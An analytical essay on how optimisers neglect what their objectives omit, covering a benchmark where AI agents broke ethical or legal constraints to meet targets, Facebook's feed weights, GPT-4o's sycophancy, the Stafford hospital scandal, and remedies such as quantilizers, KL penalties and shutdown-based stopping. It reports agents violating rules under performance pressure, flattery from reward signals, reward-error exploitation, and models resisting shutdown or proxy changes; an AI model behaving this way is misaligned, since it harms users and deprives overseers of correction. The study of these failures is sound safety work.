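AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, may have to meet a target while following rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests what they do when the two conflict. Each scenario has two versions. In one, the instructions directly require a particular result. In the other, they only pressure the agent to improve a performance indicator, so any decision to break a rule is more clearly the agent's own.

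The rate at which 12 language models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and for most models it was 25% or more. At least one model had a rate of zero, so a performance target doesn't make violations inevitable. Newer models may behave differently.

Some models later judged their own actions to be unethical, which the researchers call *deliberative misalignment*. Lack of knowledge can't fully explain these violations, because the same model could recognise the problem when asked to judge it. While pursuing its target, the model acted as if the constraint mattered less than its later judgement implied.

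A performance target can conflict with a rule whether or not the two compete for a limited resource. Suppose an agent schedules lorry drivers and has to increase the number of on-time deliveries. If it cuts the drivers' rest so they can drive longer, it moves a limited resource, time, from rest to deliveries. It could instead falsify the delivery records, which wouldn't move any resources. Both count as violations, so an overall violation rate can't show how often scarcity was responsible.

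### Facebook's points for anger

Facebook's feed has limited room at the top, and users have limited time to scroll, so promoting one post means showing others less. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported from internal documents that from 2017 the company's formula for scoring posts counted an emoji reaction as five likes. Facebook reasoned that posts with many reactions kept people interested.

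Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the headline because the extra weight applied to all five new emojis, including "love" and "haha". A Cato Institute commentary added that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". On those figures, anger would supply at most about 4% of the points from these two reactions. But that share is an average across posts, and a post that makes nearly everyone angry gets almost all its extra points from anger.

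For example, suppose one post has 100 likes and another has 30 angry reactions, and nothing else affects their scores.

| Weight of an angry reaction | Score of the liked post | Score of the angry post |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 150 |
| 4 | 100 | 120 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 |

According to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, an employee warned early on that the formula could fill feeds with controversial content. Facebook cut the weight of anger to four in 2018, though the same post would still come first in this example. By 2019 its data scientists had found that posts with angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxic content and low-quality news. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* adds that users said in surveys that they disliked angry reactions on their own posts.

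Facebook eventually set the weight to zero. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that the company's data scientists then found users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlation, because what people saw changed after the company changed the weight. The correlation could have arisen because angry people react more to misinformation that would have spread anyway. The published accounts don't give the size of the change, and they describe what appeared in feeds, not whether it harmed the people who read it.

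Facebook's systems could halve the score of a post they classified as bad, which was meant to protect outcomes the formula neglected. But scores had no upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion points. Half of that was still enough to put them at the top of a feed, and Nieman Lab quotes an employee who worried that demotions of civic content weren't working. Other weights were larger than the one on anger. Facebook gave live video up to 600 times the weight of other posts, and capped this at 60 times after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

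Posts therefore compete for limited space in the feed, and the formula put the wrong weights on what it counted and left out much of what mattered. Whether the harm also brought more engagement depends on what happened once the formula stopped counting anger. If people then used Facebook less, the company had been trading accuracy for engagement. Otherwise, the weight on anger was a mistake that gained the company nothing.

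### Flattery in ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The weights on these signals determine how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably added to the sycophancy because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

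Each change had looked beneficial in isolation, but their effects can add up. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.1 more than a flattering one on the main signal. The developers then add two new signals, each with a weight of 0.2, and each gives the flattering answer 0.3 more. Either signal alone adds 0.06 to the flattering answer's total, so the candid answer still scores higher. Both together add 0.12, so the flattering answer scores higher, which testing each signal separately would not reveal.

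OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't measure sycophancy, which got worse with the update while the measures the company relied on improved. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well.

This is a clear account of misweighting, but it's also a company's early account of its own error, and OpenAI words it as a belief. It doesn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, and it doesn't estimate the harm. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, mentions that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them received bad advice or acted on it.

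Scarcity played no obvious part. Giving one signal more influence over the model's behaviour leaves the others with less, but candour doesn't use up any resource that flattery requires. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April, three days after it finished releasing the update, and didn't have to give up anything else of value to do so.

### Stafford hospital

Between 2005 and 2008, many patients at the main hospital in Stafford, England, received appalling care. The local health service trust that ran the hospital was then trying to balance its budget and become a *foundation trust*, which required satisfying a regulator that it was well run. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), chaired by the barrister Robert Francis, investigated the trust.

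The trust forecast a £10 million deficit for 2006/07 unless it acted. It planned to cut costs by 8%, compared with a regional average of 5%. About 200 posts were already vacant, and managers decided to remove another 170. They calculated that number by dividing the savings they needed by the average cost of an employee. The trust's former finance director told the inquiry that it was "as crude and unscientific as that".

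By November 2006 the chief executive was forecasting a surplus of £1 million and calling the trust's performance "exemplary". But the inquiry found no evidence that anyone had assessed the risk to patients before the trust announced the cuts. A new director of nursing then began a staffing review, which reached the board in March 2008, about a month after the trust won foundation status. It found that the hospital was about 120 full-time nurses short, nearly 13% of the number it needed. Filling those posts would cost more than £3.2 million, over three times the forecast surplus. The board initially approved £1.15 million.

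In this case the shared budget was literally a financial one. Staff were the trust's largest expense, so cutting them was the obvious way to save money, but patients depended on the same staff for care. The inquiry concluded that the trust couldn't have provided the required level of service with the money it had. The trust's later finances suggest the same. The hospital took until about the start of 2011 to reach the recommended number of nurses, and in April 2010 the trust's deficit was £7.5 million, although the inquiry attributes part of its later difficulties to the scandal itself.

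The stated objective included patient care, but managers gave it far too little weight. Health service leaders wrote to trusts telling them to improve productivity without compromising care, but they checked the finances closely and generally assumed that hospital boards would protect quality. The inquiry says of these assumptions that "being implicit rather than expressed, they were forgotten". The trust had a system for rating clinical risks alongside financial ones, but the inquiry found almost no sign that anyone had used it.

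Care was hard to measure fully, but the trust had plenty of warnings. HSJ, a trade journal for the health service, reported that the trust's mortality rates had been high since April 2003. In July 2007 the board learned that more than 100 funded nursing posts were empty, and patients and their families complained persistently. However, the high mortality rates began before the 2006 cuts, so they aren't enough to show that the cuts made care worse. The evidence for that comes mainly from the staffing figures and witness testimony.

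The inquiry attributes the suffering primarily to a serious failure by the trust's board, which didn't listen to patients and staff and tolerated poor standards. It says this failure was "in part" the result of pursuing national targets for access to treatment, financial balance and foundation status at the expense of care. It has "no doubt" that years of cost-cutting profoundly affected the hospital's ability to provide a safe service. But it also describes the nursing shortage as a long-standing problem that financial targets made worse, and it blames regulators and other bodies for missing the warning signs.

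The inquiry calls the timing of the staffing review suspicious but finds too little evidence that managers deliberately held it back until the trust had won its new status. One witness did say that there was no hurry to give the board the review because acting on it would cost so much, which the inquiry considers almost as worrying.

Other trusts came under the same pressure to balance their books, and the inquiry says that the health service treated Mid Staffordshire no differently from its peers. So the budget and the targets gave managers a reason to neglect care, but they alone can't explain what happened at Stafford. A board that paid attention could have resisted or at least said publicly that it couldn't provide safe care with the money available, options that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot doesn't have.

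### Which cases fit the budget explanation?

| Case | Shared budget? | Neglected outcome measured? | Worse as the proxy improved? | Size of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging cars | yes, road space | yes | yes, suddenly | simulated only |
| Training for helpfulness | unclear | yes | yes | much lower test scores |
| Sales, votes and engagement | no | yes | usually | up to about 3 more harmful messages per 100 |
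| Targets against rules | in some scenarios, perhaps | yes | not established | violation rates up to 62.8% in tests |
| Facebook's feed | yes, space and attention | yes | probably | unknown |
| Flattery in ChatGPT | no | not before release | probably | unknown |
| Stafford hospital | yes, money and staff | partly | yes, for staffing | severe for many patients |

Stafford and the merging cars best fit the claim that scarcity leads optimisers to neglect what their objectives omit or underweight. In both cases, the optimiser took an identifiable scarce resource from the neglected outcome, and the proxy improved as a result. Facebook fits partly, because posts compete for space, but it isn't certain that misinformation earned the company anything. El and Zou's experiment and the ChatGPT update show the effects of faulty measures. They support the broader claim that optimisers neglect what their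 objectives omit or underweight, but not the claim that scarcity is the reason.

None of the cases directly tests the theorems on catastrophe. The theorems concern what happens when an optimiser pushes its proxy as far as it will go, and in the real cases people eventually stepped in. We also can't tell from these cases how often simplified objectives do harm, because journalists and investigators looked into them only after something had gone wrong.

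The cases do suggest that the two kinds of failure differ in how quickly they can be fixed. OpenAI could correct a faulty reward in days by going back to an earlier model. Stafford's managers knew by March 2007 that they had too few nurses, but the hospital took almost four more years to reach the recommended number. Correcting the objective was not enough there, because the hospital had to pay for every extra nurse from a budget that was already overspent.

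## What reduces the loss?

A loss like Stafford's can take years to repair, so it's much better to prevent one. Designers can protect what the proxy omits, correct the proxy as they go, limit how strongly a system optimises it, or hedge between several proxies. Each method works in at least one model but depends on something designers may not know.

### Holding omitted attributes fixed

An optimiser can't take resources from an attribute it must leave unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a rule to their model that the robot must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. Its proxy is true utility with those values filled in. The proxy therefore equals true utility in every state the robot can reach (Proposition 2), so raising the proxy raises true utility by the same amount.

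Under this rule, the department that starts with papers and significance both at 3 would spend its spare budget on papers, raising them to 3.58 while significance stayed at 3. It would then have to stop, just before overoptimisation begins.

The rule prevents a loss but may also prevent any gain. The content recommender starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), which already uses its whole budget. If diversity and well-being must stay at 7, the system has no room to raise revenue and engagement together, and true utility stays at 16. Moving to (5, 5, 5, 5) would raise it to 20.

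Proposition 2 also requires the proxy to weight the counted attributes correctly. Suppose the recommender starts at (5, 5, 5, 5) and must keep diversity and well-being fixed, but its proxy gives engagement three times the weight of revenue. It will move to about (2.24, 6.71, 5, 5), and true utility will fall from 20 to 18.94.

The greatest difficulty is that nobody has a list of what to protect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the attributes omitted from the objective as "a presumably large and unknown set". Some researchers have therefore tried to limit a system's overall effect on the world. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed penalising a system if the likely states of the world differ greatly from what they would have been had the system never existed. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues compared several ways of limiting a system's effect in simple simulated worlds.

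A general penalty has to be about the right size. Suppose the department scores one point for each unit of papers, but loses some fraction of a point for each unit that either attribute changes, up or down. It again starts at (3, 3), where true utility is 6.

| Penalty per unit of change | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 |
| 0.2 | (4, 2) | 6 |
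| between 0.4 and 1 | (3.58, 3) | 6.58 |
| more than 1 | (3, 3) | 6 |

The penalty must be large enough to protect significance but small enough that the department can still act. The range that works depends on how much significance each extra paper uses up, which the department doesn't know. The penalty must also respond to changes in significance, even if nobody has thought of significance as something to protect.

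### Updating the proxy

People can revise a proxy after choosing it. In another version of their model, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person check the world at regular intervals and then keep the current proxy, replace it or switch the robot off.

This doesn't help if the robot can do anything between checks. It might destroy a huge amount of significance to gain a few papers, and the proxy would still improve. By Proposition 3, the best result the person can guarantee is no change at all, by switching the robot off immediately.

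Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes from omitted attributes only to raise counted ones. The person can then choose a useful proxy by comparing the attributes' sensitivities, meaning how much true utility would rise if each attribute got a little more of the budget. Theorem 3 shows that if the proxy counts the most sensitive attributes and treats the rest as constant, then near the current state, anything an efficient robot does to raise the proxy also raises true utility.

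In the recommender at (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement are the most sensitive attributes, so the proxy counts those two. The system can keep raising them but has to stop when all four attributes reach 5 and are equally sensitive.

The guarantee holds only near the current state because sensitivities change as the system moves. Proposition 4 therefore requires the robot to move slowly enough that it cannot leave the safe area around its current state before the next check.

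Suppose the designers check the recommender when revenue and engagement have both reached 4.5 and true utility is 19.91. If both have reached 5 by the next check, true utility is 20 and the designers can switch the system off. If the system is four times as fast, both will have reached 6.5 by then, and true utility will have fallen to 18.57.

This procedure can also stop too early. Suppose the proxy can count only two attributes and the recommender is at (3, 3, 3, 8.54), worth 17.54. The first three attributes are equally sensitive, so no two stand out as the most sensitive. If the proxy counts the first two, the system might do harm by taking resources from the third. Theorem 3 gives no guarantee here, although true utility could still rise to 20.

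The method in Proposition 5 solves this by updating the proxy at each step to include only the most sensitive and least sensitive attributes, while the robot holds all others fixed. Under the model's assumptions, true utility then approaches the highest level possible within the budget.

From (1, 1, 7, 7), the recommender needs only two steps. It first trades revenue against diversity to reach (5, 1, 5, 7), worth 18, and then trades engagement against well-being to reach (5, 5, 5, 5), worth 20. It doesn't need a speed limit, because the proxy can't rise while true utility falls when the other attributes are fixed.

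### Can designers measure enough to update the proxy?

Neth objects that updating the proxy in this way requires measurements that designers lacked when they chose a proxy. Different attributes matter most in different states, so designers may eventually need to measure every attribute. To know an attribute's sensitivity, they also need to know how it affects true utility. Neth questions why designers who could measure all this would use a proxy at all.

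The objection is strongest against Proposition 5. In its second step, the recommender's proxy has to include community well-being, which the designers left out because it was hard to measure.

Theorem 3 requires less in this example because revenue and engagement remain the two most sensitive attributes up to (5, 5, 5, 5), so the proxy never has to include well-being. The designers only have to judge whether a little more revenue is worth more than the well-being it displaces. This is easy at first, when revenue is seven times as sensitive as well-being. By the time revenue and engagement reach 4.5, they are only about 1.2 times as sensitive as the other two attributes, and a rough judgement could easily be wrong.

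Marklund and colleagues suggest that AI systems could keep learning what people want after they start acting. The designers could give feedback on what they see, and the system could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and learn from its surroundings. Getting the proxy right at the start would then be less important. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such learning would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

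Every version of this remedy requires the system to let people change its proxy. A system has an incentive to prevent the change if it expects to score higher on its current proxy by doing so, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the system allows the change.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes a less demanding rule called "chill optimization". People construct the best proxy they can and let the optimiser pursue it. If true utility starts to fall, they stop the optimiser, look for a better proxy and try again. They need to be able to tell whether things are getting better or worse overall, but they don't have to measure true utility or know which attribute is getting worse.

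This rule limits how long true utility keeps falling, and it prevents more loss the sooner people notice the fall. It can't guarantee the best result, or even an improvement, because true utility may start falling immediately.

In the earlier case, a department starts at (3.58, 3), its significance cannot fall below −100, and each month it closes half of the remaining gap to its highest possible publication count.

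| Months before the department stops | True utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.58 |
| 1 | 6.13 |
| 3 | 4.54 |
| 6 | 1.66 |

If other researchers take six months to read the new papers and complain, the department will lose about three quarters of its true utility before it stops, and stopping won't bring back what it has lost.

Neth points out that delays like this are only one reason why people may misjudge the trend. True utility may also depend on things nobody can measure, or change for reasons unrelated to the proxy. If the university cuts the department's funding, research may get worse even though the publication target is helping, and the head may drop the target. A generous new grant could hide the damage from a harmful target.

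Neth thinks the rule suits public policy fairly well, although laws and institutions sometimes keep a policy going after it has started to fail. The rule could also suit AI, if the system lets people switch it off. Some evidence suggests that language models resist being shut down, though Neth considers it unclear how much of this is role-play. Neth still thinks it is probably easier to build a system that accepts being switched off than to find the best proxy for every state of the world.

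### Choosing at random from good options

Designers can also limit optimisation pressure from the start, so that the system never looks for the state with the highest score. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one such design, the *quantilizer*. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market even if this causes a crash.

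A quantilizer starts with a *base distribution*, such as the range of strategies human traders might use. It ranks these strategies by their proxy score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random, weighted by how often the traders would use it.

Suppose there are a million equally likely strategies, and only the ten most profitable cause a crash. The profits from the others are spread evenly between 0 and 100.

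| Strategies the system chooses from | Average profit without a crash | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| all | 50 | 1 in 100,000 |
| top 10% | 95 | 1 in 10,000 |
| top 1% | 99.5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| top 0.1% | 99.95 | 1 in 100 |
| the most profitable only | none | certain |

Choosing from the top 10% captures most of the profit at little risk. After that, each tenfold cut in *q* adds less profit than the last and makes a crash ten times as likely. Quantilizing does well with these numbers because ordinary profits stop at 100. If the best harmless strategy earned a million, a system that chose from the top 10% would almost always miss it.

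The table also illustrates the general bound on harm. A quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction *q* and divides the remaining probabilities by *q* so that they add up to 1. No strategy can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. If harm is never negative, it follows that

expected harm ≤ (expected harm under the base distribution) / *q*.

Quantilizing has an advantage over holding attributes fixed because its bound covers harms that nobody has listed. Designers don't need to know what the harm is or which strategies cause it.

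The bound is useful only if ordinary behaviour is very safe. If human traders cause a crash 1% of the time, a system that chooses from the top 1% of their actions could cause one every time without breaking the bound. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that harms missing from a proxy are probably rare in human behaviour, because people who design a reward may forget some failures but are unlikely to forget the mistakes they often make themselves. The post adds that quantilizing gives the best worst-case result if omissions can only make the true outcome worse than its proxy score.

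Quantilizing works well against the thin spike described earlier, which leads a maximiser to the worst state. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% of states gets an average true utility of about 0.95, because only about 0.3% of those states are on the spike.

Choosing at random from the highest-scoring options works badly if all of them are harmful. For example, if a department can reach the top 1% of publication counts only by giving up significance, a random choice from that 1% will still sacrifice significance.

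Repeated use also weakens the protection. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash per use becomes a 63% chance of at least one crash over 1,000 independent uses. The protection is also weaker against plans that take several decisions. If the system chooses from the top 1% at each of three decisions, a particular three-part plan can become up to a million times as likely as it was among human traders.

*explained simply quantilizers*, another LessWrong post, says the design trades some capability for more safety and is purely theoretical so far. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a supporter of building risk-averse AI systems instead also said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. These systems would be risk-averse because each extra unit of resources is worth less to them than the last. They can still maximise expected utility, so ordinary training might suit them better. But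 diminishing returns alone don't protect an omitted attribute. The proxy still rises whenever the system takes more resources, so the argument that omitted attributes end at their minimum values still applies.

Cross and colleagues cite their theorems on catastrophic proxies as a reason to limit optimisation pressure, for example with quantilizers, and to avoid relying only on training before release. But the theorems concern unlimited pressure and don't establish which finite level is safe.

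### Is there a right amount of pressure?

Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, some amount of pressure does more good than none. They call this result *Goldilocks' Law*. It concerns a system that starts from the policies that would be best if it knew nothing about its environment or what people want. The system then maximises

λ × (expected proxy score) − (divergence from the starting policies).

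Here λ is the optimisation pressure. The divergence is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. It is the sum of *P* log(*P*/*Q*) over all the possibilities, where *P* is the new probability of each possibility and *Q* is the old one. It's zero when the two sets are the same, and large when something that was very rare becomes common.

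The law applies only if some of the starting policies might turn out to be better than others. In that case, for any limit on how much information the proxy carries, optimising some proxy within that limit at some level of pressure will beat the best uninformed behaviour.

For example, suppose a system can follow either of two policies, one worth 0.8 and the other 0.4, but nobody knows which is which. Choosing at random is worth 0.6 on average. If a proxy usually gives the better policy a higher score, a little optimisation might raise the chance of choosing that policy from 50% to 60%, which would raise the average to 0.64. The proxy needs only a fraction of a bit of information for this, whereas a proxy that is safe under full optimisation might need millions of bits.

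Goldilocks' Law doesn't identify the proxy, the level of pressure or the size of the gain. It also doesn't cover every proxy. If a proxy ranked the two policies the wrong way round, any pressure would make things worse.

The Boltzmann optimiser in the spike example maximises an expression of this kind, so it shows how hard it could be to find the right level. The same pressure that destroyed most of the value with the original spike worked almost perfectly with a thinner one, so to choose the right level, the designers would have to know the size of an error they hadn't found.

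Developers limit optimisation pressure by stopping training early or by keeping the trained system close to an earlier version. Marklund and colleagues interpret both methods as limits on how much the system learns about its environment. Both methods also limit how useful the system can become, so the researchers consider reducing the risk without reducing capability an important open problem.

### Can a system stay close to its starting behaviour and still fail?

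Developers often train language models using a reward learned from human judgements, and subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. They hope that the reward is accurate enough near the original model's behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this approach can fail if the reward sometimes contains enormous errors.

The proxy can be written as true utility plus an error. The outcome depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer under the original model. The error is *heavy-tailed* if their probability eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

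Suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*² in a heavy-tailed case and *e*^(−*t*) in a light-tailed one. A model can raise its average reward by about 10 or more by producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of its answers, or errors above a million in one answer in 100,000, and otherwise behaving as before. The table gives the KL divergence for each approach.

| Size of the errors | Share of answers | KL divergence, heavy-tailed | KL divergence, light-tailed |
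|---|---|---|---|
| above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| above 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the errors are heavy-tailed, the model can reduce the penalty almost to zero by producing rarer and larger errors. If they are light-tailed, huge errors are so unlikely to begin with that producing them even occasionally leads to a large penalty.

In the heavy-tailed case, a model can therefore earn an arbitrarily high reward while behaving almost exactly like the original. If true utility is light-tailed, it ends up no higher than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this failure to improve "catastrophic Goodhart", but it is much milder than the collapse of true utility in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

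Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty can raise true utility to any level if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit.

However, scarcity breaks the assumption that the proxy's error is independent of true utility. The department's true utility is *x* + *y* and its proxy is *x*, so the error is −*y*. When the department uses its limited resources to raise *x*, significance (*y*) falls and the error grows. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of true utility, and they mention the limited resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work as one reason why extreme optimisation might do harm.

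A limit on divergence can itself become a scarce resource. Kwa and colleagues imagine a model that may diverge from the original only by a fixed amount. It can use this allowance to give better answers, to exploit errors in the reward more often, or to exploit larger errors. Once the reward from errors is large, the model gains more reward by giving up quality and exploiting larger errors than by exploiting errors less often. They therefore think true utility would likely end up close to its starting level.

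The same problem affects a system that, much like a quantilizer, chooses at random among all options above a threshold score. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of true utility and have a heavy enough tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average true utility back to its original level. An extremely high score is then much more likely to come from a huge error than from a very good answer.

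### Are real reward errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, one small and one medium-sized. They gave both models 30,000 random strings of text, and also gave the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, 16,000 strings written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, but Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

Random samples rarely contain the most extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. Using the best one they found in 1% of answers would add less than 0.03 to the average reward but, because the string is so improbable, would produce a KL divergence of 13.35. Optimisation would therefore create very little incentive to use it.

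The results are reassuring about these two reward models because light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors. They don't prove it, since the experiments didn't measure the errors themselves. The results also come from models that are small by current standards, and Kwa and colleagues warn that rewards from other sources could have heavier tails.

Developers can remove a heavy tail of reward errors by capping the reward for each answer. Limiting only how much the average reward counts isn't enough, because a model can still get nearly the maximum by exploiting a few enormous errors, and it then does best by copying the original model in everything else. Even with heavy-tailed errors, failure isn't certain. A model can also earn a high reward in other ways, and training may lead it to one of those.

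Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain why this kind of training has worked so far. Its success may also depend on how the errors happen to be distributed, and that distribution could change when developers adopt a new reward.

### Hedging between possible weights

If designers don't know the right weights, they can choose several plausible sets and maximise the average score across them. Whether the result is balanced depends on whether returns diminish.

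Suppose people have a budget of 10 units to divide between two goods, *a* and *b*. One good matters twice as much as the other, and each is equally likely to be the one that matters more. With linear returns, true utility is either 2*a* + *b* or *a* + 2*b*. With diminishing returns, it is either 2√*a* + √*b* or √*a* + 2√*b*.

| Division of the budget | Linear, if *a* matters more | Linear, if *b* matters more | Diminishing, if *a* matters more | Diminishing, if *b* matters more |
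|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 20 | 10 | 6.32 | 3.16 |
| (8, 2) | 18 | 12 | 7.07 | 5.66 |
| (5, 5) | 15 | 15 | 6.71 | 6.71 |

With linear returns, every division of the budget has the same average, 15, so maximising the average does not favour the balanced one. If the chance that *a* matters more rises to just 51%, an optimiser that maximises the average will put the whole budget into *a*.

With diminishing returns, the equal division has the highest average, 6.71. Designers who guessed that *a* mattered more would choose (8, 2), which averages 6.36. A 51% chance that *a* matters more moves the best division only slightly, to about (5.07, 4.93).

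A small doubt about the objective can prevent a large loss if the budget is curved. Suppose the head of department thinks there is a 1% chance that significance (*y*) matters as much as the number of papers (*x*), and that otherwise it doesn't matter at all. The average objective is then *x* + 0.01*y*, which prevents most of the loss from ignoring significance when its floor is −100. On a straight budget, the department would still cut significance to its floor despite the same doubt.

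An optimiser can be more cautious and choose the option whose lowest score across the candidate objectives is highest. In the linear example, it would choose (5, 5), where the worse of the two results is 15. Neth mentions a related machine-learning technique, in which developers check that the system does well on every proxy in a set. Extreme caution can be wasteful, though, because one absurd candidate could determine the choice.

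Averaging also requires a common scale. Multiplying every value of √*a* + 2√*b* by 100 doesn't change how that candidate ranks the options, but it makes the candidate dominate the average. The optimiser will then choose about (2, 8), nearly the same division as if the designers had been sure that *b* mattered more.

*Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* raises a more basic objection, that designers who couldn't specify the right utility function now have to specify the right probabilities over possible utility functions. They may manage this when they know what matters and are unsure only how much each thing matters. But if nobody has thought of significance, every candidate utility function gives it zero weight. Their average does too, so an optimiser with a shared budget will still reduce significance to its minimum.
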